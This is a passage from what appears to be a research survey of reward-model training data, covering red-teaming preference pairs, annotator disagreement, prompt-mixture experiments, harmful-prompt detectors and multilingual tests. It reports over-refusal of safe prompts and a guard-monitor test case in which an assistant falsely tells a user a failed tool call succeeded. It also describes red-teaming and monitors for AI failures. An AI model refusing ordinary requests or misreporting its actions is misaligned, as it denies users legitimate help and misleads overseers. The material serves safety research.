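The biggest gaps are in prompts that combine two kinds of difficulty. Anthropic's red-teaming pairs are the only public ones in the table that put hostile requests inside longer conversations, apart from any that SynPref-40M took from its sources. None of the public datasets was designed to collect hostile requests in languages other than English. Meta collected both kinds of prompt but hasn't published its comparisons.

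### When the winning reply is also a bad one

In Anthropic's red-teaming data, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, so the other reply counts as the better one. The conversation then continued from the reply they picked. By the fourth turn, the model may already have complied with several requests, and both new replies may be harmful.

Bai and colleagues chose this procedure so that workers could fully exploit the model and explore its bad behaviour. They later thought the procedure had made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and advised other teams to have workers pick the reply that takes the conversation in a better direction.

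In an independent audit (*Beyond the Safety Bundle*), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations labelled the less harmful of a pair in the red-teaming data. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5%, the model failed to answer, for instance by producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. The other 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse.

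Only one auditor read each conversation, and only once, so another reader would have sorted some of them differently. A harmful reply that won its comparison isn't a labelling mistake, since the workers were only comparing replies. The figures still matter for what a reward model can learn. As in the worked example, it learns nothing about refusing from a pair in which both replies comply. When a confused reply beats a harmful one, the model learns to prefer confusion. That is useful if the only alternative is harmful, but it does little to make the model score a clear, polite refusal above "I don't understand the question".

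Some of the red-teaming prompts weren't hostile. One worker asked whether time only flows forward, and another asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. Workers still had to say which of two replies was more harmful, and often there was no sensible answer. The team dropped pairs with the weakest preference, which would have removed some of these. But any remaining pair in which a non-answer was labelled less harmful trained the reward model to favour not answering a harmless question.

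Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small language models on the data, using a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training on the helpfulness part alone, the models refused fewer than 2% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. After training on the full dataset, they refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of the safe ones. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding counted as a refusal. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be confusion of the kind the audit found in the winning replies.

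Refusals also varied with the people a prompt mentioned. One model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming part of the data, whereas "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness part. To test whether this imbalance was the cause, the team removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained the models again. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for one model and from 26% to 21% for another, but rose by one percentage point for the third. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing less overall.

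### How often annotators disagree

Labels can also be wrong because annotators judge differently from the people who will use the labels. Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, compared with about 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators. The Anthropic sample included both helpfulness and red-teaming data, and its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

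Annotators' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. Mistakes that most annotators make don't cancel out. For example, workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and a reward model can learn to reward those links.

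BeaverTails annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a reply was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two replies was less harmful and 62% on which was more helpful. Guessing would give about 50% agreement on each. Annotators found it much easier to judge whether a reply was safe than to compare two replies, perhaps because in many pairs both replies were safe or both were unsafe.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the individual votes behind two datasets of mostly real user requests. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four votes per pair, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. Some annotators strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of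 all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Three of the researchers identified why annotators disagreed, using a list of causes they built from 100 divided pairs in each dataset and checked on 50 more. A disagreement could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request had more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
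| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Layout of the reply | 20% | 32% |
| Whether to object on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but the samples do separate causes that need different remedies. If a request has two readings, annotators are guessing what the user meant, and the person who wrote it could tell them. For instance, "Pretend you are a PostgreSQL server" might be a request for a description of the database software or for a simulation of it.

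Annotators sometimes agree that the assistant should refuse but disagree about how, because the developer hasn't told them which kind of refusal it wants. A written rule can help in these cases, as Mu and colleagues found. Clearer instructions can't settle a difference of values, as when one annotator objects to any physical punishment of pets and another wants the assistant to list acceptable kinds. The developer then has to choose a side or let the assistant's answer vary.

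HelpSteer2 has no disagreements over safety objections or styles of refusal, probably because few of its prompts call for either. NVIDIA also filters out much of the other disagreement. For HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, it keeps the three votes that agree most and drops a pair if even those are far apart. After this filtering, agreement on HelpSteer3 is 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues got 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with the disagreements left in, but they used differences between ratings instead of direct comparisons, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Dropping divided pairs gives cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the ambiguous prompts.

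### What a single label teaches

Suppose that 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B for one kind of ambiguous prompt. If a developer trains on every vote, the reward model should learn a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If five people vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins about 68% of the time and the gap becomes 0.77. RLHF then enlarges the difference. With β = 5, an assistant that initially gave A and B equally often would give A 88% of the time under a gap of 0.41, and 98% of the time under a gap of 0.77, even though 40% of people prefer B.

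Keeping every vote helps less in practice than this arithmetic implies, because the reward model also has to identify which prompts divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, which run from 1 to 5. When they trained it on one combined rating per reply, its scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 on average when annotators agreed and by 1.22 when they divided, rising to 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences on both sides. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem.

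Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply, with a wide spread indicating likely disagreement. They took random pairs of replies, one that had divided annotators and one on which annotators had agreed, and measured how often the model gave the divided pair the stronger signal of disagreement. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure and a perfect model would score 1. Their model scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models.

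Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges pick a clear winner even when human annotators disagree. On one benchmark, the judges also gave assistants lower scores for refusing unsafe prompts or asking clarifying questions. Datasets labelled by a language model, such as UltraFeedback, may therefore contain clear preferences on prompts where people disagree about which response is better.

In early experiments that they didn't report in full, Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team (2025) saw reward models rely on superficial features such as formatting when the training data mixed opposite preferences. Writing down what each pair was meant to reward reduced the problem. The team also found conversations in which a user asked something vague and both replies asked for clarification in different words. Nobody could say which reply was better, so those pairs had to be removed.

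### Judging a clarifying question by what happens next

A clarifying question is hard to label because its value depends on the rest of the conversation, which annotators usually don't see. Someone who compares a complete answer with a question may favour the answer because it looks finished, even if it assumes the wrong meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why assistants rarely ask. They proposed letting the conversation continue before anyone labels the response.

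Suppose that 60% of the people who ask a question about "football" mean the American game and 40% mean soccer. When annotators see only the first reply, an answer about the American game can easily beat a clarifying question because it satisfies 60% of people immediately. Under the new method, each person answers the clarifying question, the assistant replies again, and the label depends on how many people get the answer they wanted. If the second reply is always right, the clarifying question wins by 100% to 60%. If the second reply is right only half the time, the clarifying question loses by 50% to 60%. A tie goes to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

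The team tested the method on short factual questions with three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. Simulated users replaced human annotators, and each wanted one of the answers people had recorded for the question in earlier datasets. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous. The main measure, F1, combines how many of the wanted answers a model gave with how many of its answers were right. Models trained on the new labels scored 4% to 5% higher on F1 than those trained on ordinary labels, and the method also improved their decisions about when to ask by about 3%.

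The gain came from changing the label rule while the kind of question stayed the same, so adding ambiguous prompts to a dataset may achieve little if annotators still judge only the first reply. The experiment was an easy case, though, because each question had a known set of answers and the simulated users always said what they meant. With boundary prompts, it is often unclear whether the user intends harm, and a user who does has good reason to lie when the assistant asks. Labels based on later turns would therefore need some simulated users who lie.

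## Experiments that change the mix of training prompts

Letting a conversation continue before anyone labels it changes the label rule but keeps the prompts the same. To measure what the training prompts contribute, an experiment has to change the prompts and keep the label rule the same. The best-known experiment on training prompts, which Bai and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022, changed both. Other researchers have since reproduced its main result, but it is still weaker evidence about prompt coverage than it looks.

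### Anthropic's mixture experiment

Anthropic collected its helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons separately, so it could mix them in any proportion. It trained reward models on eleven mixtures, from 100% helpfulness to 100% red-teaming data in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, the number of red-teaming comparisons available, so no model could do better just by having more data. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

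Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on red-teaming data scored far below 50% on held-out comparisons of the other kind. Suppose a user asks for help robbing a bank, and one reply suggests a quiet time of day while the other asks what the user means. A model trained only on helpfulness data has learned to prefer the informative reply, but in red-teaming data the clarifying question is labeled better. Models trained only on red-teaming data probably fail for a similar reason. Vague replies often beat harmful ones in that data, so a model can learn to give low scores to full answers to ordinary requests.

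Training on a mixture of both kinds of data fixed most of this. The large models' average accuracy on the two tests rose steeply as soon as the mixture included some of the missing kind, then changed little across the middle mixtures (a 10% step is only 4,200 comparisons). The small models improved more gradually and had a distinct best mixture in the middle.

The team also tried changing the weight of the red-teaming comparisons instead of their number. Multiplying the penalty on those comparisons by 10 lowered the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones. In terms of the worked example, a larger model learns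 the weight w3 more easily.

Adding a new kind of prompt doesn't always involve a trade-off. When the team also mixed its own data with OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each part as models trained on that part alone. The qualities that make a summary good don't conflict with those that make an answer helpful, whereas the most helpful answer to a red-teaming prompt is often the most harmful one.

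### A replication on small open models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) repeated the comparison with the public version of Anthropic's data. It used six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Each was trained on helpfulness pairs, on red-teaming pairs and on both, with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models. The tests came from public benchmarks, so the prompts and replies were new to the models.

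| Test pairs | Correct choice | Trained on helpfulness pairs | Trained on red-teaming pairs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Easy chat questions | Better answer | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |

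The first two columns of scores show the 2022 result in a more extreme form. On dangerous requests, the helpfulness-trained models preferred the harmful text to the refusal almost every time. The models trained on red-teaming pairs made the opposite mistake, preferring a refusal to an answer on 94% of XSTest's safe prompts.

The models trained on red-teaming data scored 98.7% on XSTest's unsafe prompts, but a model that always prefers refusals would score 100%. With safe and unsafe prompts weighted equally, the red-teaming-trained models averaged 52% and the helpfulness-trained models averaged 51%. Neither group could tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Models trained on both kinds of data averaged 75%.

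This replication didn't hold the amount of data fixed. The combined set had about 161,000 pairs, roughly a quarter of them from red-teaming, so the models trained on it also had the most training data. Extra data of the same kind seems unlikely to explain a rise from 11.5% to 86.1%, but it may account for a few percentage points.

The 41.6% on dangerous requests is the table's strongest evidence against the view that prompt coverage is enough. These models had trained on about 42,000 red-teaming comparisons and still preferred the harmful text more often than not. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the winning replies in this data are good refusals, which probably explains the result. The red-teaming pairs do little to train the model to score a clear refusal highly when the helpfulness pairs train it to do the opposite.

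The effect of model size replicated only partly. The smallest SmolLM2 model, at 135 million parameters, scored 64.4% on held-out pairs from the mixture it trained on, against 70.3% and 70.6% for models trained and tested on one kind of pair. At 1.7 billion parameters the three figures were 73.2%, 74.5% and 73.8%, so the loss from mixing nearly disappeared, as it did in Anthropic's larger models. In the GPT-2 family, the largest model lost as much from mixing as the smallest.

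On one of the tests, LLMBar, the helpfulness-trained models also failed on ordinary prompts of the kind they had trained on. LLMBar is a set of trick comparisons that pair a correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. On its subset built from neighbouring questions, the helpfulness-trained models scored 23.5% and the red-teaming-trained models scored 74.3%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that the red-teaming data taught a general dislike of elaborate replies, and the wrong answers in this subset are often the more elaborate ones. The 17.8% on easy chat questions fits the simpler explanation better.

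To see why mixing lowers accuracy, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. The sets for helpfulness and red-teaming overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. In the models trained on both kinds, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one kind changed accuracy on either test by at most 1.2 points. Copying activity from the single-purpose models into the shared neurons tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which model the activity came from. The two kinds of training seem to compete for the same parts of a small network.

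### Separating the prompts from the label rule

Accuracy far below 50% indicates that a reward model learned a rule that gives wrong answers on the new prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, though, the test labels followed a different rule from the training labels. If annotators had relabelled the red-teaming test by asking which reply was more helpful, the helpfulness-trained model might have scored well above 50% on hostile prompts it had never seen. So the experiment can't support the strong hypothesis, that a reward model's scores are unusable on kinds of prompt missing from its training data, without an argument about which rule the scores should follow. Developers do want the assistant to refuse some requests, and the scores would mislead them about those requests, even if they rank replies fairly accurately by helpfulness.

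A cleaner experiment would use one label rule for every prompt, such as "prefer the reply that best follows the assistant's guidelines", where the guidelines call for refusing some requests. Researchers would train one reward model on ordinary prompts only and another on the same number of pairs, some with hostile prompts. They would then relabel all the pairs by helpfulness alone and train two more models the same way. All four would start from the same language model and be tested on the same new hostile prompts, where the better reply is the one that best follows the guidelines. The worked example includes a prediction for each model.

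| Training prompts | Labelled by helpfulness | Labelled by the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | Prefers the harmful answer | Prefers the harmful answer |
| Ordinary and hostile | Prefers the harmful answer | Prefers the refusal |

Only one of the four models learns to prefer the refusal. Adding hostile prompts does not help if annotators judge the responses by helpfulness, and changing the rule does not help if the data has no prompts on which the two rules disagree. If this is right, it makes little sense to divide the 2022 failure between the prompts and the labels, because the developer needs both the right prompts and the right labels.

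Pretraining can make the prediction wrong, particularly in the top right cell. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 models belong in that cell, yet they did well on safety pairs, having started from a model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. The missing experiment would show how much of this ability a starting model has without such training.

No published experiment from 2023 to 2026 seems to fill in all four cells for reward models trained on equal amounts of data, and Le and colleagues leave separating such causes to future work. Several experiments vary one factor and hold at least part of the other fixed.

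The label rule is the easier factor to isolate. In one comparison in *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators gave a single overall preference for each pair instead of separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The assistant trained on the single preference gained much less in harmlessness. Annotators also found the combined judgement harder. When the team inspected 10% of the labels, it approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. Ji and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of verdict from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both sets of labels cover the same prompts and replies, so any difference between the two models comes from the rule. However, nearly all the prompts concern harm, so the dataset can't be used to test what happens when hostile prompts are missing.

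A rule can also carry over to prompts outside the data it came from. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) trained reward models to recognise a few undesirable traits in an AI assistant's replies, then tested them on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was less harmful. The largest trait model, with 175 billion parameters, was more accurate than a reward model trained only on helpfulness. But accuracy fell as the trait models grew, perhaps because larger models learned the specific traits more precisely and relied less on a general sense of harm.

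Other work keeps the criterion and changes the data. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tests whether reward models built on LLaMA can learn to judge instruction-following on one kind of data and then judge it on another. The team built 69 such shifts, and the models transferred remarkably well across those labeled extreme. This counts against the strong hypothesis, because the test data differed greatly from the training data but the criterion stayed the same. The team then chose 15 harder shifts, many designed to expose a particular wrong lesson that a model might have learned. Even the best training methods were close to chance or worse on six of these. The models often preferred replies that sounded like ordinary internet text to replies that followed the instruction.

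These results suggest that how unfamiliar a prompt looks doesn't reliably predict whether a reward model will fail on it. The model may do well on a very different subject if the same features still mark the better reply, but it can fail on a prompt close to the training data if a feature that used to mark the better reply now marks the worse one. Boundary prompts are often of this second type.

### A scorer that had only seen attacks

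A smaller experiment comes closest to changing only the prompts. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to score how harmful a chatbot's replies were, using red-teaming conversations that workers had rated from 0 (no harm) to 4 (a lot of harm). The model also gave high harm scores to replies to everyday instructions and to safe advice, such as an explanation of why people should cycle instead of driving to reduce pollution.

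The team suspected that the scorer had failed because its training set contained only red-teaming questions. To test this, they added 2,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant conversations, and gave each one a harm rating of 0. The new scorer rated the everyday replies and the safe advice as harmless, and it still rated chatbots with more safety training as less harmful on hostile requests.

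A rating of 0 meant the same thing before and after the examples were added, so the change in prompts may well be the cause. But the added examples all had the same rating, so the scorer could have partly learned that text resembling OpenAssistant is harmless. It can't have learned only that, because the everyday instructions in the test came from a different dataset.

The scorer is also more vulnerable than a reward model because it learns ratings for single conversations. When a model learns from pairs, anything it adds to the score for the prompt itself cancels out, like w2 in the worked example, but this doesn't happen with single ratings. If every training prompt is an attack, the scorer has no examples from which to learn a low rating for an innocent question, and it can treat a high rating as normal. Bianchi and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence about harm classifiers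 and weaker evidence about reward models.

### Two comparisons between released models

In 2023, Meta reported a result similar to Anthropic's with much larger models. It tested its own reward models for Llama 2-Chat and some public ones on several preference datasets, including Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons. On those comparisons, SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model trained on Reddit users' preferences and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, scored 34.2%. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 71.0%, slightly below the 74.7% of its safety reward model.

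The 37-point difference fits the idea that including some hostile prompts in the training data is enough to raise a model's score on red-teaming data. Meta's helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of its safety comparisons and of public datasets. But Meta's list of public datasets includes Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons, so the model may have trained on the same kind of pair used in the test. The two models also trained on very different amounts of data and started from different language models, with Meta's already trained to chat. The 34.2% is more informative than the gap because it shows another helpfulness-trained model scoring well below 50% on red-teaming data.

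Meta tried several mixtures of training data for its safety reward model and settled on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. It found the helpfulness data especially valuable for pairs in which both replies were safe, which made up almost half of its safety comparisons. The choice between two safe replies depends mostly on which is more useful, and safety data alone may not teach that.

Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta, two seven-billion-parameter chat assistants, are a closer match. According to Lambert and colleagues, both were trained on preference data from UltraFeedback and differ only in how their developers filtered it. The developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, so Lambert and colleagues scored each response by comparing the probabilities the model gave it before and after preference training.

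On RewardBench's safety pairs, alpha scored 74.3% and beta 61.0%. Lambert and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of refusals from the training data. A model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%, higher than beta, because refusal is the right choice for 490 of the 740 pairs. On ordinary chat pairs, beta did better than alpha, with 95.3% against 91.6%.

The filtering seems to have removed a type of reply, so the comparison is evidence about response coverage, whether or not the filtering also removed any type of prompt.

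The experiment also has just one model on each side, and it uses DPO models. Razin and colleagues found that DPO models used as reward models generalise worse than ordinary reward models. The gap persisted when the ordinary reward models learned from every position in the reply, and when the DPO scores left out the comparison with the reference model. The 13-point drop in a DPO model may therefore overstate what the same filtering would do to an ordinary reward model.

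### Can a model notice an unfamiliar prompt?

A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar prompts would do less damage if the system could recognise those prompts. To test whether it could, Bai and colleagues built a detector that measured how far a prompt was from typical helpfulness prompts. At first, they gave the detector no hostile prompts.

For each helpfulness prompt, they recorded the activations at one layer of a language model, which form a long list of numbers. From these lists they calculated the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new prompt with activations x is

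score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose helpfulness prompts typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another. A prompt 5 away from the average scores 0.25 if it differs in the wide direction and 25 if it differs in the narrow one.

The team improved the detector by subtracting a second distance, which uses only the spread of each number and ignores how the numbers vary together. The difference mostly reflects unusual combinations. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are both fairly common in adults, but few people have both.

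They judged the detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hostile prompts the detector catches against the share of ordinary prompts it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen hostile prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

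The best detector used the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model and had an AUROC of about 0.85. Training the detector on ten hostile prompts raised this to 0.94 ± 0.02. A model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten hostile prompts, so those examples helped about as much as making the model 4,000 times larger.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most hostile prompts. If the scores for hostile and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary prompts would catch about 43% of hostile ones. With an AUROC of 0.94, it would catch about 71%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were hostile, the detector with the 0.94 AUROC would flag about 71 of them, along with 495 ordinary requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a detector for a small Qwen model that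 had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 65% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

That paper also helps to explain why ten examples had such a large effect. Detectors trained on labelled prompts had an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward in three families of language model, and detectors trained without labels scored lower at every layer. The networks already represent something close to harmful intent, so a detector needs only a few labels to find it. But training on helpfulness data doesn't teach a reward model to use that information, because it never helps to predict which reply is preferred. This may be why helpfulness-trained models rank replies to hostile prompts so badly even though the prompts are easy to tell apart.

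Later detectors that learn only from safe prompts score much higher. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and got an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance, against 0.733 with Euclidean distance. Their full method, fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts, compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours among the safe ones. When set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best existing safety tool they tested flagged 75.2%.

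The safe prompts in that test came from instruction datasets, so the detector may have been distinguishing tweets from instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much such differences between datasets can inflate scores. Fomin trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100) under the standard method, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, than when he kept a whole dataset out of training. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues' detector is less exposed to this problem because the same pool of crowdworkers wrote both kinds of prompt through nearly the same interface.

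In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether detecting unfamiliar cases improves a safety system. They trained guard models, which label a conversation safe or unsafe, on 85,164 conversations built from the prompts in Anthropic's data. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, then tested the guards on them. In one kind, an assistant tells the user that a software tool worked when it had returned an error. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labeled "safe", so a guard could learn that tool calls are always fine.

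At a threshold that raised few false alarms on familiar safe conversations, the guards caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding two detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model), raised this to 45%. This was a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combined system still missed more than half of the failures. Unfamiliarity is only weak evidence of a problem, and it produces false alarms on harmless prompts of a new kind. It is even weaker evidence for a reward model, because it can't indicate which of two replies should score higher.

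## Tests of transfer to other languages and longer conversations

Comparing languages is a cleaner test of prompt coverage than Anthropic's mixture experiment, because the better reply in a pair usually stays better after translation. In Anthropic's experiment, the label rule changed along with the prompts. If a reward model ranks a pair correctly in English but incorrectly in Turkish, the error comes from how it handles Turkish.

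A complete transfer test needs three accuracy figures. Suppose a reward model trained on English pairs scores 70% on new English pairs and 62% on the same pairs in Turkish, while a second model trained on an equal number of Turkish pairs scores 68% on the Turkish test. The English-trained model is well above chance in Turkish, which counts against the strong hypothesis. The second model's six-point lead is the accuracy lost by leaving Turkish out of the preference data, and it supports the weak hypothesis. The second model's Turkish score is still two points below the first model's English score, perhaps because the base language model was pretrained on less Turkish than English. Many published tests give only the first two figures, so readers can't tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from missing preference data or weak pretraining.

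### A reward model that failed in languages it had trained on

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that averaged 63.3% accuracy in high-resource languages, which have plenty of text for training language models, and 49.4% in low-resource languages, which have little. The training set included all of these languages, so English-only preference data does not explain the near-random score in low-resource languages.

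The team built that set by running Anthropic's English comparisons through a machine translation model, then trained one reward model on all the versions together, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The high-resource languages were English, Simplified Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian. The mixture was balanced across languages, so a shortage of preference pairs in the low-resource group can't explain the failure. The team also tried adding pairs built from similar questions that need different answers, like the RAM and ROM questions described earlier, but the low-resource average rose only to 49.9%.

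The team blames pretraining. If Llama 2 had processed very little Igbo, its hidden representation of an Igbo reply may contain almost no information about harmfulness for preference training to use. To test this, the team repeated its supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on translated text in many languages. ALMA's share of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower than ordinary Llama 2's in both low-resource languages (68.2% compared with 70.6%) and high-resource languages (55.0% compared with 57.4%), so the extra pretraining did not help low-resource languages more. The experiment measured the assistant's answers, not the reward model's accuracy.

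Bad translation could also produce a score of 49.4%. A translation model that is weak in Kamba may garble both replies in a pair so badly that the difference between them disappears. The reward model would then have nothing to learn from in training, and the translated test pairs would have no right answer. The team acknowledges that translation added noise to its measurements of harmful answers. Human translations of the test pairs would help show how much of the failure came from bad translation.

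RLHF with the reward model raised the fine-tuned assistant's share of harmful answers from 57.4% to 66.0% in high-resource languages and from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource ones. The increase was about as large in high-resource languages, where the reward model was above chance, so its random scores in low-resource languages can't be the whole reason that RLHF failed.

### Finished reward models in 23 languages

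*M-RewardBench* tests existing reward models trained mostly on English. Its team machine-translated the pairs from RewardBench, had people check the translations, and removed prompts with several errors or with concepts that don't carry over from English. The team then compared each model's English score with its average in the other languages.

The average drop was 3% for generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict, such as LLM judges. Classifiers, the ordinary kind of reward model that outputs a score, and DPO models used as reward models each dropped by more than 8% on average. The largest drop was 6% for a generative model and more than 13% for each of the other two types.

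The table gives results for seven of the ten best models. The safety column compares accuracy on translated safety pairs with accuracy on the English originals, and the last two columns give overall accuracy in each model's weakest and strongest languages.

| Model | Type | Change on safety pairs, in points | Weakest language | Strongest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | −3.2 | Persian, 81.9% | French, 85.2% |
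| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | −4.8 | Korean, 74.3% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | −8.5 | Korean, 73.2% | French, 77.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | LLM judge | +2.9 | Korean, 68.6% | Italian, 73.3% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | −3.4 | Hebrew, 64.0% | Spanish, 79.8% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | −11.7 | Greek, 60.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO model | −11.5 | Persian, 57.5% | German, 73.6% |

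Across the top ten models, accuracy on safety pairs fell by almost six points on average under translation. It fell about as much on ordinary chat questions and trick questions, and by two points on reasoning, so safety judgements don't seem unusually fragile. The safety pairs include both requests that an assistant should refuse and requests that it should answer, so the drop could mean that more harmful answers scored above refusals, more refusals scored above good answers, or both.

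All of these scores are above chance, even the 57.5% in Persian, which is evidence against the strong hypothesis for these languages. However, the published scores cover no language from sub-Saharan Africa, where three of the five low-resource languages in *The Language Barrier* are spoken.

Gemma 2 9B, a judge, and URM Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier, are about the same size and have almost the same average accuracy, 76.6% and 76.2%. The judge's accuracy varies by less than four points between languages, while the classifier's varies by almost 16. One possible reason is that a judge uses everything its language model learned, whereas preference training on mostly English pairs may tie a classifier's score to features that only English text has. The two models also started from different language models, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

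### Preference data in one language or in 72

Reward models have improved since then. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with R3, an earlier family trained only on English. The table includes two larger NVIDIA judges, one trained on English pairs and the other on almost twice as many, some in 13 other languages. MM-Eval is a separate test of reward models in 18 languages.

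| Model | Languages in its judge training | RewardBench, English | M-RewardBench, 23 languages | MM-Eval, 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None (general assistant) | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| R3, from Qwen3-14B | English | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| mR3, from Qwen3-14B | 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| NVIDIA judge, 49 billion parameters | English | 88.7% | 88.3% | 75.5% |
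| NVIDIA judge, 49 billion parameters | English and 13 others | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% |

Training Qwen3-14B on English alone raised its English accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered its accuracy in other languages by less than half a point. The version trained on 72 languages beat the English-only version by 1.1 points on M-RewardBench and 2.0 on MM-Eval. This supports the weak hypothesis, but the effect is small, and part of it may come from training set size, since the English-only version had about 4,000 examples. For the NVIDIA judges, the extra data helped about as much in English as in other languages, which suggests that the added pairs mattered more than the added languages.

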